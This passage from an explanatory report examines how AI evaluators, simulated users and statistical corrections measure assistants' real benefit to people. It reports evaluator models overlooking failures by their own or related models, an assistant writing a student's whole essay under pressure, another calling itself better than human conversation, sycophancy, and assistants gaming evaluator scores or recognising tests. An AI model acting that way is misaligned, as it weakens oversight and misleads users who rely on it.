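The bias can extend to related models. GPT-5 overlooked failures by gpt-oss-120b about 12 times as often as failures by unrelated models. In turn, gpt-oss-120b overlooked GPT-5's failures 9 times as often as those of unrelated models, compared with 6 times for its own failures. If it simply favoured itself, the ratio would be higher for its own failures. The more likely reason for the difference is that GPT-5's failures were harder to spot.

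Bodhwani and colleagues found a same-family advantage among their customer-service agents, whose success they could check in a database. Claude Opus 4.8 scored Claude agents higher than GPT-5.5 did, and it did so by a wider margin than for other agents:

(Opus − GPT-5.5, for Claude agents) − (Opus − GPT-5.5, for other agents) = 0.75 points out of 7

They attribute this to self-preference by Opus. But the same number would result if Opus were fair and GPT-5.5 scored Claude agents too low, and the rest of their data somewhat supports that reading. Two versions of an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 completed the most tasks. Opus 4.8 ranked them fourth and sixth, behind three GPT agents, while GPT-5.5 ranked them ninth and eighth. So the Claude evaluator ranked the best Claude agents too low, and the GPT evaluator ranked them even lower. The evaluators also scored how well agents followed company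 policy, so their rankings needn't match the success rates exactly. The gap of 0.75 shows that the two evaluators score Claude agents differently, but it doesn't show which of them is biased.

Models from different companies can also be related. Developers often train a new model on text written by another model, so the new one may pick up some of that model's tendencies. In *Preference Leakage* (2025), Li, Sun and colleagues found that evaluators favour models trained on data the evaluators generated. A company could choose another company's model as its evaluator and still have this problem, and outsiders usually can't see enough of the training data to rule it out.

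Models trained separately may also resemble each other because they are trained on much of the same public text with similar methods. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) measured similarity as how much more two models' mistakes overlap than would be expected by chance, given their accuracy. It found that evaluators gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved.

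Shared mistakes would be a problem even if evaluators had no preference for their own or related models' answers. Suppose an assistant tells someone that a medicine is safe with alcohol, repeating an error that was common in its training data. An evaluator that learned the same error will approve the answer, no matter which company made the evaluator.

### Why a panel is worth less than its size

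A common remedy is to average the scores of several evaluators. If their errors were independent, five evaluators would reduce the random error in the score a good deal. But if every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, averaging n equally accurate evaluators is only as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With five evaluators and a correlation of 0.6, that is 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5.

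| Number of evaluators | ρ = 0.15 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 5.2 | 3.0 | 1.6 |

If evaluators' errors have a correlation of ρ, adding more evaluators can never provide the equivalent of more than 1/ρ independent ones, which is about 1.7 when ρ is 0.6. A company would gain more from adding one evaluator that makes different mistakes than from adding fifteen that repeat the mistakes of those it already has.

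What matters is how much the evaluators' errors correlate, since their scores should correlate anyway if they are all measuring the same quality. Pombal and colleagues isolated the errors by looking only at tests that every model's code had failed. The right verdict was always "failed", so if five evaluators agreed more than chance would predict, they must have been making the same mistakes. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.15. On a benchmark of simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, it was 0.31, though only 60 outputs qualified. If we use those figures as ρ, a panel of five is equivalent to about 3.1 independent evaluators on the code tests and 2.2 on the simple instructions. Both are better than 1.5, but errors may correlate more on questions about helpfulness, which have no definite answer.

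The five-model panel reduced GPT-5's ratio on code from 20.2 to 4.2. A majority required three votes, so even if GPT-5 always voted for its own code, at least two models from other companies must have made the same mistake each time the panel marked a failed test as passed. Self-preference is therefore unlikely to explain much of the remaining 4.2.

Averaging four evaluators didn't help with closely matched agents, which Bodhwani and colleagues attributed to shared mistakes, but their breakdown shows that the mistakes only partly overlapped. They compared five sets of scores on 87 close pairs. At least one set got the order wrong for 60 pairs, but 22 of those were misordered by only one set, and only four by all five.

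The formula also covers only random error. Adding evaluators, like adding conversations, does nothing to remove a bias that they all share.

### Testing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to use an evaluator from another developer. Bodhwani and colleagues recommend this when a company sets the minimum score for accepting an agent, because an advantage of 0.75 points could turn a rejection into an acceptance. Using another developer's evaluator removes direct self-preference, but that evaluator may be biased against the product or share its blind spots. A company that uses evaluators from two or three other developers could at least see whether they agree about how its product compares with others.

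Hiding who wrote an answer is easy but doesn't eliminate the bias. Pombal and colleagues found it in evaluators that received no author names, perhaps because models can recognise their own style. Other researchers have tried to disguise answers by replacing words or paraphrasing. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to one of those experiments, two of the three models had no excess preference for a disguise to remove, and the third had an excess of 6.5 points. Paraphrasing also changes the answer being scored. If an assistant explained a diagnosis kindly, a flat paraphrase would remove some of what helped the patient.

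Clear criteria reduce self-preference somewhat. Pombal and colleagues found much more self-preference when an evaluator chose between two answers than when it marked them separately. But the results on code show that even a checkable criterion doesn't eliminate self-preference if a language model does the checking. Where the task allows, companies can avoid the problem by running the code or looking up the booking.

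Giving the evaluator more time to reason doesn't seem to reduce self-preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 0.98 on the simple instructions with its default settings. With reasoning, its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but its ratio also rose, to about 1.6. The intervals overlap, so the increase in the ratio may be due to chance, but there is no sign of a decrease. Roytburg and colleagues likewise found that asking models to reason step by step reduced self-preference in some cases and increased it in others.

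A more technical approach is to change the evaluator's internal activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text. In *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), an earlier paper led by Roytburg, researchers compared the activations in cases with and without self-preference, found the direction in which they differ, and pushed the activations the other way while the model was scoring. The later control shows that this adjustment could target uncertainty instead if most of the examples labelled as self-preference are really guesses on hard questions. The method also requires access to a model's internals, so a company could use it on its own model or an open one but not on a competitor's.

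Human audits are the most independent check. A company can mix its assistant's answers with other models' answers, have people score them without knowing the source, and calculate the excess as for o1's feedback. If the only other answers were written by humans, the company couldn't distinguish a preference for its own model from a preference for AI writing. However, auditors who read the same transcripts as the evaluator will also miss what happened afterwards.

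### When a developer's model rates its own usefulness

Most of these experiments test whether an evaluator would rank models unfairly. But a developer's report on its own assistant usually covers only that assistant, so self-preference looks the same as general leniency. The difference matters little to a reader who wants to know how often the assistant succeeded, because both make the reported success rate too high.

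A lenient evaluator inflates the success rate more when the assistant fails more often. Suppose an assistant succeeds in 60% of conversations and the evaluator passes every success. If it also passes 2% of the failures, the company will report a success rate of 61%. If it passes 38% of the failures, as GPT-5 did with its own code, the company will report 75%. GPT-5's leniency raised its score on the programming benchmark by only two points because nearly all its code was correct. Conversations about someone's job or health probably fail more often, and the failures are harder to see.

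If a company always uses its latest model as the evaluator, the reported success rate can change over time because the evaluator has changed. The company can check for this by having the new evaluator rescore a sample of old conversations. Using the scores for training would be riskier, because an assistant trained to score well with a related evaluator will learn to produce whatever that evaluator overrates. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to make this happen sooner.

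In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August, and disclosed that its own models had made the ratings. The models rated who led the work rather than how good it was, so the experiments above don't directly show how biased the ratings might be.

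A constant tendency to give Claude too much credit couldn't easily explain the rise. If the evaluator had wrongly credited Claude with 10% of the work that people led, the February figure would have been at least about 10%. But the tendency may have grown. In February, it may usually have been obvious that a person was in charge. By August, more projects may have involved an agent working for hours on an idea that a researcher had suggested in one sentence, which would have given the evaluator more chances to err in Claude's favour. Anthropic could test this by asking the researchers involved, and a model from another company, to rate the same sample of projects from both months.

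That test would address the model's bias but not Anthropic's interest in the result. Anthropic decides what counts as leading, which projects to include and whether to publish the figure. If a competitor's model applied Anthropic's definition to Anthropic's sample, the result would still be subject to those decisions, even if the model were unbiased. A high figure wouldn't necessarily benefit Anthropic, because it can impress customers and investors but also alarm regulators.

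An independent team could use Claude as its evaluator without sharing Anthropic's interest in the result, but it would still have to check Claude for self-preference. To limit the effect of a company's interest, outsiders need to choose the definition of benefit and the sample before anyone has seen the scores, and be free to publish whatever they find.

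## Simulated users and benchmarks of human impact

Outsiders who want to test an assistant against their own definition of benefit rarely have access to a company's transcripts, but they can generate conversations by having a language model play the user. Developers can do the same to test a new version before real users have talked to it. Bodhwani and colleagues tested customer-service agents this way on tasks whose results a program could mostly check, and had an AI evaluator score the conversations. A newer benchmark uses the same method to assess effects on people's learning, relationships and health, which no program can check.

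### Ten assistants and 48,540 conversations

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), is a project of the MIT Media Lab and several other institutions. It draws 809 yes-or-no criteria from 26 benchmarks. Of these criteria, 460 describe something an assistant should do, such as encouraging users to spend time with other people, and 349 describe something it should avoid, such as calling users pet names.

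For each of the 809 criteria, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. Claude Sonnet 5 then played the user in each version for up to six exchanges with each of ten assistants, producing 48,540 conversations. GPT-5.6 Luna read each conversation and recorded whether the behaviour had occurred.

In the researchers' example, a learner can't decide between a design course and a programming course and asks the assistant to choose. A few messages later, the learner might mention that enrolment is about to close. The assistant passes if it invites the learner to weigh the options against their own interests, but not if it only writes the comparison for them.

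The assistants showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the conversations that tested for one, and avoided the undesirable behaviour in 53.1%. They did worst on learning and skill development, at 45.9% and 16.3%. In one conversation, a student with a deadline asked for a thesis and outline for a psychology paper. Claude Sonnet 5 first asked for the student's own ideas, but when the student pressed, it wrote the whole essay and called it "ready to paste in".

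The simulated users were told to provoke failures and to change tactics if the assistant resisted, so these figures don't measure how often it behaves badly in ordinary use. Reviewers judged that 70.9% of a sample of conversations put significant or extreme pressure on the assistant.

The gap between 68.7% and 53.1% is also hard to interpret. An assistant passes a desirable criterion if the evaluator finds the behaviour, and an undesirable one if it doesn't. Suppose the evaluator over-reports each kind of behaviour by five percentage points. The correct pass rates would then be 63.7% and 58.1%, and the gap would shrink by nearly two thirds.

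The models used as the evaluator and the simulated user were also among the ten assistants tested. GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, both from the evaluator's family, came first and second on both kinds of criterion. This could reflect self-preference, or they may be the best of the ten. The evaluator wasn't told which behaviours counted as good, which probably leaves less room for self-preference than a general quality score would.

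### What the experts agreed about

Nineteen outside experts reviewed 162 conversations covering 18 of the 809 criteria. The evaluator matched the majority human verdict in 83.3% of cases, with a kappa of 0.667. Only 36 of the conversations, from four criteria, had more than one reviewer. If the 83.3% covers only those 36, the evaluator matched 30 of them, and the true agreement rate could be from about 68% to 92%. If it covers all 162, most of the majority verdicts came from a single reviewer.

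The experts also disagreed with each other, most of all about whether an assistant had supported someone's learning step by step (Krippendorff's α = 0.12). That estimate comes from only nine conversations, but it covers the area where the assistants scored worst.

Even perfect agreement would show only that the evaluator can tell whether a behaviour occurred, such as the assistant asking learners about their interests. It would not show that learners who are asked choose better courses. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues accept this and describe their criteria as proxies for human impact. The chatbot that gave hints in the Turkish maths trial would probably have passed many of the learning criteria, though it did not raise exam scores.

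Some of the criteria may not describe a benefit or harm. Reviewers questioned whether feeling close to an AI is always harmful, and whether encouraging "real-world" connection should include talking to people online. In 20 of 33 assessments, they judged that the example conversations adequately tested the criterion. On one benchmark about assistants intruding on people's planning, all ten assistants failed every undesirable criterion in every conversation. The researchers say they need to audit that result before blaming the assistants.

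### A medical trial with real and simulated patients

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) compared real and simulated users on the same problems. They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of a health problem and asked them to respond as if it were their own. Participants named the conditions that might explain it and chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some were randomly assigned to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and trusted websites.

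The researchers also gave the full descriptions directly to the models, and later repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Model given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

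People using a model chose the right level of care about as often as the control group, but they were less likely to name a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

In the transcripts of conversations with people, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time, partly because people left things out. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information. People then had trouble picking out the right suggestion. Of the conditions in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, compared with 34.0% of those the models mentioned.

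Simulated patients had much less trouble than real people, so a company relying on them could have reached the opposite conclusion to the trial's. The odds ratio implies that at most about 48% of the control group's answers included a relevant condition. The simulated patients' rate of 60.7% would therefore suggest that the models helped, although real people using them did worse than the control group.

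Simulated patients were also poor predictors of which cases people would find difficult. When their accuracy on the level of care was ten points higher for one case than for another, real people's accuracy was only two or three points higher, with wide margins of error. For naming conditions, Bean and colleagues found no relationship. The relationship for level of care is weak partly because the simulated patients' results varied so little within each case. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, all ten simulated patients were right or all ten were wrong. When one set of scores jumps between 0% and 100% while the other varies less, the slope relating them will be shallow even if both rank the cases in the same order.

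The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking about missing symptoms. The participants weren't ill, and someone with a sudden, severe headache might describe it more fully than someone reading about one, or might be too frightened to describe it well.

### How simulated customers differ from real ones

Two studies compared real and simulated users in more detail, in customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on the 165 tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of the benchmark that Bodhwani and colleagues used. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each team used the same agent for real and simulated customers.

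| Measure | Study | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer messages with polite phrases | Seshadri and colleagues | 19.9% | 39.2% |
| Customer messages with polite phrases | Zhou and colleagues | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Short customer messages | Zhou and colleagues | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Customer messages with a question | Seshadri and colleagues | 9.8% | 18.8% |
| Failures that were the agent's fault alone | Seshadri and colleagues | 24.5% | 48.9% |
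| Tasks the agent completed | Zhou and colleagues | 63.6% | Up to 77.8% |

(For politeness and short messages, the simulated user from Zhou and colleagues is GPT-4o.)

A simulated customer often opens with a name, an email address and an order number, while a person just asks for help with a return. When the agent makes a mistake, people are more likely to complain, while simulated customers tend to politely try another approach. These differences make the agent's job easier and change which failures a developer sees. Seshadri and colleagues examined failed conversations with people and found that 62.2% of the failures came from the customer's side, for example through a misunderstanding. A developer who tested only with simulated customers might not work on handling such failures.

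The choice of simulated user also affects scores. The same agent's success rate on the retail tasks was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A company that upgraded its simulated user and its agent together could mistake the effect of the new simulated user for an improvement in the agent.

Averages can hide these errors. Seshadri and colleagues chose their 18 tasks so that the agent's average success rate with simulated customers was 50%, which is close to the 45.2% it achieved with American participants. But the agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on the tasks it had never completed with simulated customers, and with only 39.0% on the tasks it had completed 60% of the time. Chance explains some of the gap on the tasks it had never completed. The researchers had tried each task five times with simulated customers, and an agent that completes a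 task one time in five has a 33% chance of failing all five attempts.

The agent also served some people worse than others. It completed 50.6% of tasks for American speakers of standard English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A test with one generic simulated customer produces a single success rate, so it can't detect such a gap.

Better instructions might help, but the evidence is mixed. Seshadri and colleagues partly reduced the errors for some groups by telling simulated customers to be less polite. When Zhou and colleagues wrote instructions based on their findings, some behaviours became more realistic, but the overall score for resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

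People aren't a perfect standard in these studies. The participants were playing a role, and in Zhou and colleagues' study they rated 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures as successful. The researchers see this as a weakness of the automatic check, and the benchmark has known errors. But the participants couldn't see the database, so some were probably in the same position as the customer whose T-shirt order never changed.

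### Whether the ranking survives

If simulated users raised every assistant's score by ten points, a developer could still use them to choose between assistants. The ranking becomes unreliable when some assistants gain more than others from simulated users being easier to help than real people.

Suppose assistant A solves 80% of problems when the user explains everything and 50% when the user leaves something out. Assistant B, which asks more questions, solves 75% and 65%. If 90% of simulated users explain everything but only 40% of real users do, then

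| | With simulated users | With real users |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 77% | 62% |
| Assistant B | 74% | 69% |

The developer would release A, although B helps more people.

We can't tell from the two customer-service studies how often this happens, because they compared users and not agents. *SimulatorArena* (2025) offers more direct evidence, from 909 conversations in which people used assistants for maths tutoring or writing documents. When simulated users were given a profile of a person's background and writing style, the resulting ratings of assistants had a Spearman correlation of about 0.7 with human judgements. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the simulated ratings would put about three in four pairs in the same order as people did, compared with half by guessing. That is accurate enough to separate good assistants from bad ones, but not to choose between two similar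 versions. The correlation is also with people's ratings, so it doesn't show whether simulated users can predict how much people learned.

Using several simulated users helps only if they have different faults. Bodhwani and colleagues, for example, used two models to simulate customers, but both may have been more cooperative than real customers.

### What simulation is good for

Zhou and colleagues still recommend simulation for quick experiments and broad comparisons. Its most obvious benefit is safety. A developer shouldn't have to try an untested version of an assistant on people who are suicidal or losing touch with reality to find out how it responds to them.

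For such cases, the simulated user doesn't need to be typical. In one ImpactBench conversation, a user complained that her sister never listened, and Gemini 3.7 Flash eventually described itself as a better outlet than "a flawed human conversation". The reply shows that the assistant can say this under pressure, even if real users rarely push it that far. But an assistant that passes might still fail with real people, or might have recognised that it was being tested.

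Simulation is also repeatable, so a developer can run the same scenarios on the old and new versions of an assistant and look for behaviours that have become worse. Even a crude set of simulated conversations might have caught the sycophancy in OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

Small changes would be hard to detect, though. ImpactBench has six conversations per criterion for each assistant, so one different verdict changes that criterion's pass rate by 17 percentage points. When the evaluator scored 240 conversations three times each, it gave the same verdict every time for 82.5% of them. A developer would need to group related criteria or run each scenario many times.

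Simulated users aren't vastly cheaper per session than human participants, but they produce data much faster. Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations*, spent $0.48 on each simulated visit to a bank's or retailer's website, while Bean and colleagues paid their participants about £1.20 per conversation. Bean and colleagues also had to recruit people, obtain ethical approval and spend almost eight weeks collecting data, whereas a developer could run thousands of simulated conversations overnight.

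Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated users for broad comparisons of agents, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds. That would be a reasonable approach for most products. It would show whether the assistant behaves the same way with people as with simulated users, but not whether its behaviour benefits them.

### From a benchmark score to a user's life

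For a single behaviour, such as asking guiding questions, we can write the missing link roughly as

change in average benefit = d × (r₂ − r₁)

where r₁ and r₂ are how often the old and new versions of an assistant show the behaviour with real users, and d is how much better off a user is, on average, when it happens. ImpactBench estimates r with simulated users under pressure. Its criteria assume that d is positive for desirable behaviours and negative for undesirable ones, but the benchmark doesn't measure d.

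Suppose a new version of an assistant asks guiding questions in 66% of study sessions, up from 46%, and that asking them raises a student's later exam score by 0.1 standard deviations. The average gain from the new version would be 0.02 standard deviations. A trial comparing the two versions would need about 39,000 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain. A trial could instead measure the effect of guiding questions directly, by randomly assigning students to an assistant that always asks them or to one that never does. That trial would need only about 1,600 students in each group.

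Nobody could do this for all 809 criteria, but learning would be a sensible place to start, because exams taken without AI already measure it. Researchers could also randomly assign people to several assistants with very different ImpactBench scores and see whether the higher-scoring ones led to better results months later. With only ten assistants, the correlation between scores and results would have to be at least 0.63 to be statistically significant, so researchers could easily miss a moderate relationship.

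The value of d will also vary between people, so a company could not learn from a trial with students whether its office customers benefit from the same behaviour.

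## Correcting an AI evaluator with measured outcomes

A company may have AI scores for a million conversations but measured outcomes for only a few hundred. If it chose those few hundred at random, it can use them to estimate how far off the scores are on average, then correct the average for the whole million. Survey statisticians have long used this approach to combine a small, careful survey with cheap records. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended it to the predictions of any machine-learning model, however unreliable.

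### Many scores and a few outcomes

For an average, the method is

corrected average = average score over all N conversations + average of (outcome − score) over the n measured ones

Suppose an AI evaluator estimates that users saved an average of 60 minutes per conversation across 100,000 conversations. The company then looks up the true saving in 400 randomly chosen conversations and finds that the evaluator's estimates were 25 minutes too high on average. The corrected average is 60 − 25 = 35 minutes. If the individual errors have a standard deviation of 80 minutes, the standard error is 80/√400 = 4 minutes, and the 95% interval runs from about 27 to 43 minutes. This calculation leaves out the sampling error in the average of the 100,000 estimates because it is too small to matter.

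The correction works even if the evaluator is inaccurate. Any constant bias raises the average score and lowers the correction by the same amount, so it cancels out. A bad evaluator widens the confidence interval rather than biasing the estimate. If the company had treated the scores as measurements, it would have reported 60 minutes with a margin of error of less than a minute.

The company could also ignore the scores and average the 400 outcomes. If the outcomes have a standard deviation of 100 minutes, the margin would be about 10 minutes instead of 8, and the company would need 625 measured cases to reach 8 without the scores. But if the standard deviation is only 70 minutes, including the scores makes the estimate less precise. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version of the formula that avoids this by multiplying every score by a weight, λ. Setting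 λ to 0 ignores the evaluator, and setting it to 1 gives the original formula. *PPI++* (2023) introduced a way to choose λ automatically.

With the best weight and a very large number of scores, n measured cases are worth

n / (1 − ρ²)

cases without an evaluator, where ρ is the correlation between scores and outcomes.

| Correlation between scores and outcomes | What 400 measured cases are worth |
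|---|---|
| 0.3 | 440 |
| 0.5 | 533 |
| 0.7 | 784 |
| 0.9 | 2,105 |

In Anthropic's test, Claude's estimates of how long software tickets took had a log correlation of 0.46 with the tracked times. If an evaluator predicted time savings equally well, combining its predictions with 400 measured cases would give an estimate about as precise as 510 measured cases alone. Most of the precision therefore comes from the measured outcomes unless the evaluator is very good.

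Narrowing the margin from 8 minutes to 4 would take 1,600 measured cases. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) had 34 human estimates for checking its evaluator. With that many measured cases, the margin would be 27 minutes. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for planning such studies and warns that researchers who count predictions as real measurements will collect too few real measurements.

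The company also shouldn't develop the evaluator on the cases it uses to correct it. If it kept rewording the rubric until the scores matched the 400 outcomes, the evaluator's errors would be smaller on those cases than on others. It could set some cases aside for the correction, but that wastes scarce data. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, instead rotate the cases so that each one is used both to train the predictor and to measure its errors, but never for the same version of the predictor.

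Correcting the average score doesn't make the score for any one conversation accurate. Suppose the scores are accurate for programming and 50 minutes too high for writing, and each makes up half the cases. Subtracting 25 minutes from every score fixes the overall average but leaves programming scores 25 minutes too low and writing scores 25 minutes too high. The company could correct each kind of work separately, but with 200 cases of each, each correction would have a margin of error of about 11 minutes.

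### Replacing an outcome that nobody can observe

The example assumed that the company could look up how much time each of the 400 people had saved. It can't, because each person did the task either with the assistant or without it. Randomly assigning access solves this problem for the average. Let T be 1 for someone who gets the assistant and 0 for someone who doesn't, p the probability of getting it, and Y the person's result. We can then calculate a stand-in for each person's benefit, which statisticians call a *pseudo-outcome*:

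Z = Y(T − p) / (p(1 − p))

When half of the people get access, Z is 2Y for those with the assistant and −2Y for those without. Higher values of Y have to be better, so we can set Y to minus the number of minutes. Someone who took 50 minutes with the assistant gets a Z of −100, and someone who took 85 minutes without it gets +170. Neither figure is a believable estimate of the minutes that person saved, but their average is 35. Over many people, the average of Z approaches the average result with access minus the average result without it, so the company can use Z as the outcome in the correction formula.

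Z is noisy, however. If times average 50 minutes with the assistant and 85 without, with a standard deviation of 60 in each group, then Z has a standard deviation of about 180. A margin of 8 minutes would require about 2,000 people instead of 400. Subtracting a typical value, such as 67.5 minutes, from each time before computing Z leaves Z's average unchanged and reduces the number of people to 900, the same as for an ordinary comparison of two groups. But 450 of them would have to work without the assistant. Giving 90% of people access would reduce that to 250 but raise the total to 2,500.

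People without access leave no transcript for an evaluator. To score both groups, the company could have everyone describe their task before the random assignment, as the developers did in METR's 2025 trial. The evaluator would estimate from the description how long the task should take, and the company would compare each person's time with that estimate instead of with 67.5 minutes. If the estimates accounted for 21% of the variation in times, as Claude's did on a logarithmic scale for the tickets, the company would need about 710 people instead of 900.

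The company could then have the evaluator read the transcripts of everyone with access. If the evaluator estimated an average saving of 60 minutes and the trial measured 35, the company would know that the evaluator's average was about 25 minutes too high for those people and tasks, but not which individual estimates were furthest off.

### Standing in for an outcome that comes later

Some outcomes take months to appear. A *surrogate outcome* is a short-term measure used in place of a later one, such as a test next week in place of an exam next summer. The Amazon team tried to do this with a surrogate index, which combines several short-term measures. Researchers usually fit such an index to older data that include the later outcome, then apply it to a new experiment that has only short-term results.

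*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) gives the assumptions this requires besides random assignment. *Surrogacy* means that once we know people's short-term results and background, also knowing whether they had the assistant doesn't help predict their later outcome. *Comparability* means that the short-term results predict the later outcome in the same way in the old data and the new experiment. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) applies the method to price discounts for subscribers. Surrogacy there means that a discount affects later revenue only through what the company has already measured, such as how much subscribers read and pay in the first months. The assumption would fail if subscribers who got a discount read just as much but resented the return to full price and cancelled a year later.

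Surrogacy is implausible when an assistant can do the work that the short-term measure records. In the Turkish maths trial, the plain chatbot raised the number of practice problems students solved but lowered their exam scores. The number solved would have been a natural surrogate for the exam, since students who solve more problems usually know more maths. Statisticians call it the *surrogate paradox* when a change improves a measure that normally goes with better outcomes but makes the outcome worse.

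Surrogates can mislead even if the assistant affects the outcome only through the short-term measure. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that something unrecorded may influence both the short-term measure and the outcome. Motivated students, for example, practise more and also do better on exams for other reasons. Suppose each extra hour of practice goes with four more exam points in the old data, but practice itself produces only one of them. If an assistant gets students to practise for an extra hour, the surrogate index will predict a gain of four points, but they will gain only one.

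A company that has run many experiments can reduce this problem. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which covers practice in industry, distinguishes surrogates learned by observing users from surrogates learned from experiments. With past experiments, a company can check whether the changes that improved the short-term measure also improved the later outcome. Differences in motivation between people don't distort the result, because each experiment assigned people at random. But past experiments may not predict the effect of a change that works differently, such as one that makes the assistant more agreeable when the earlier changes all made answers faster.

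### Checking the correction for each new version

An AI evaluator's score stands in for a measure that is harder to obtain. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) treat it that way in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, and they test whether the correction still holds instead of assuming it does.

The researchers took 4,961 requests that people had sent to Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots, and generated answers from five set-ups of Meta's Llama models. A cheap evaluator, GPT-4.1 nano, scored every answer, and so did GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much and served as the reference. For one set-up, the researchers fitted a curve that converts the GPT-4.1 nano score into the expected GPT-5 score. The curve can never fall as the GPT-4.1 nano score rises. A second version also accounts for the answer's length, since evaluators often overrate long answers.

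For every other set-up, Landesberg and Narayan then checked whether the average difference between the GPT-5 score and the predicted score (GPT-5 minus predicted) was zero. The correction passed for a repeat of the original set-up, a larger model and a version with different instructions. It failed for a set-up that they had told to be unhelpful, where the predictions were on average 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. They suggest using about 50 to 200 reference scores for each check, and recommend refitting the curve or not reporting a level when a check fails.

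Calibration mattered much more for the level of the scores than for the ranking. In 50 repetitions, the 95% intervals based on raw scores never contained the right value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. The raw scores already put 90.9% of pairs of set-ups in the right order, and the correction that included length raised this only to 94.4%.

These figures don't measure user benefit, because the reference was GPT-5, another AI evaluator. If GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 nano both overrated a confident wrong answer, the check would not detect the error. The same method would work with measured outcomes in place of GPT-5, but outcomes are more expensive to measure and vary more.

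Passing the check may also be weak evidence when the sample is small. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, a check with 100 reference scores has a margin of error of about 0.04. It would detect an error of 0.31 but usually miss one of 0.02, which could be as large as the difference between this month's assistant and last month's. Landesberg and Narayan also note that an average error of zero can hide errors in opposite directions for different groups. A correction that seems sound overall can then fail on a new mix of people, as Bodhwani and colleagues' correction did on types of customer they had left out when fitting it.

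### When the correction goes wrong

A correction can easily go wrong if a company measures outcomes only for the people who respond. Suppose it invites 1,000 randomly chosen users to a follow-up and 400 take part. The evaluator overestimates the time saved by an average of 25 minutes for these 400 and 45 minutes for the other 600, many of whom gave up on the assistant's answer and saw no point in discussing it. Across all 1,000 users, the average error is 37 minutes and the true average saving is 23 minutes, which is outside the corrected estimate's interval of 27 to 43 minutes.

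If the company knows which users tend not to respond, it can adjust for that. For example, if new users reply half as often as experienced ones, it can count each new user's reply twice. This works only if the new users who reply resemble those who don't. Missing data can also make an assistant look less useful than it is. In METR's second trial, some developers withheld the tasks best suited to AI, so the estimate of time saved was too low.

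New users can make an old correction wrong even if everyone responds. Suppose the evaluator's estimates are 10 minutes too high for office workers and 40 minutes too high for students, and the company measured equal numbers of each. Its correction is 25 minutes, but if students later make up 80% of users, it should be 34. The company can calculate this without measuring new outcomes, as long as it knows the error for each group and those errors haven't changed. A new model is harder to correct for because it can change the errors themselves. If people start giving it projects they would never have done themselves, last year's short tasks are weak evidence of the evaluator's error on those projects.

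Using the score as a target causes a different problem. Suppose an evaluator's score is the sum of real benefit and polish, which vary independently and by equal amounts in a company's current answers. An answer that scores one point higher then provides half a point more benefit on average, and a calibration curve will show this. Suppose the company then trains a new version to score well. If polish is easier to produce, the score might rise by ten points without any change in benefit. The curve, which was accurate before the training, would incorrectly predict a five-point gain in benefit.

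Even a company that never trains on the score will overrate the versions it selects. If it tests 20 equally good versions and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top score will be about 3.7 points too high on average.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain that developers train on such scores anyway because ratings and engagement are available immediately and in bulk, while what matters to users often happens weeks after a conversation and is hard to observe. They want developers to offer at least one optional mode that aims for long-term wellbeing, using measures such as whether people regret a decision and whether they make progress toward their goals. Those measures would be better targets, but an assistant trained to reduce reported regret might learn to persuade people that they had chosen well.

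Optimisation invalidates the old correction, but the method still works. If the company measures outcomes for a fresh random sample of people using the new version, the corrected average is unbiased again, though the margin of error may be wider because the scores now contain less information about outcomes. The company should keep some of these outcomes out of both training and the choice between versions, so that it still has data to check against.

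### Finding out what happened to users

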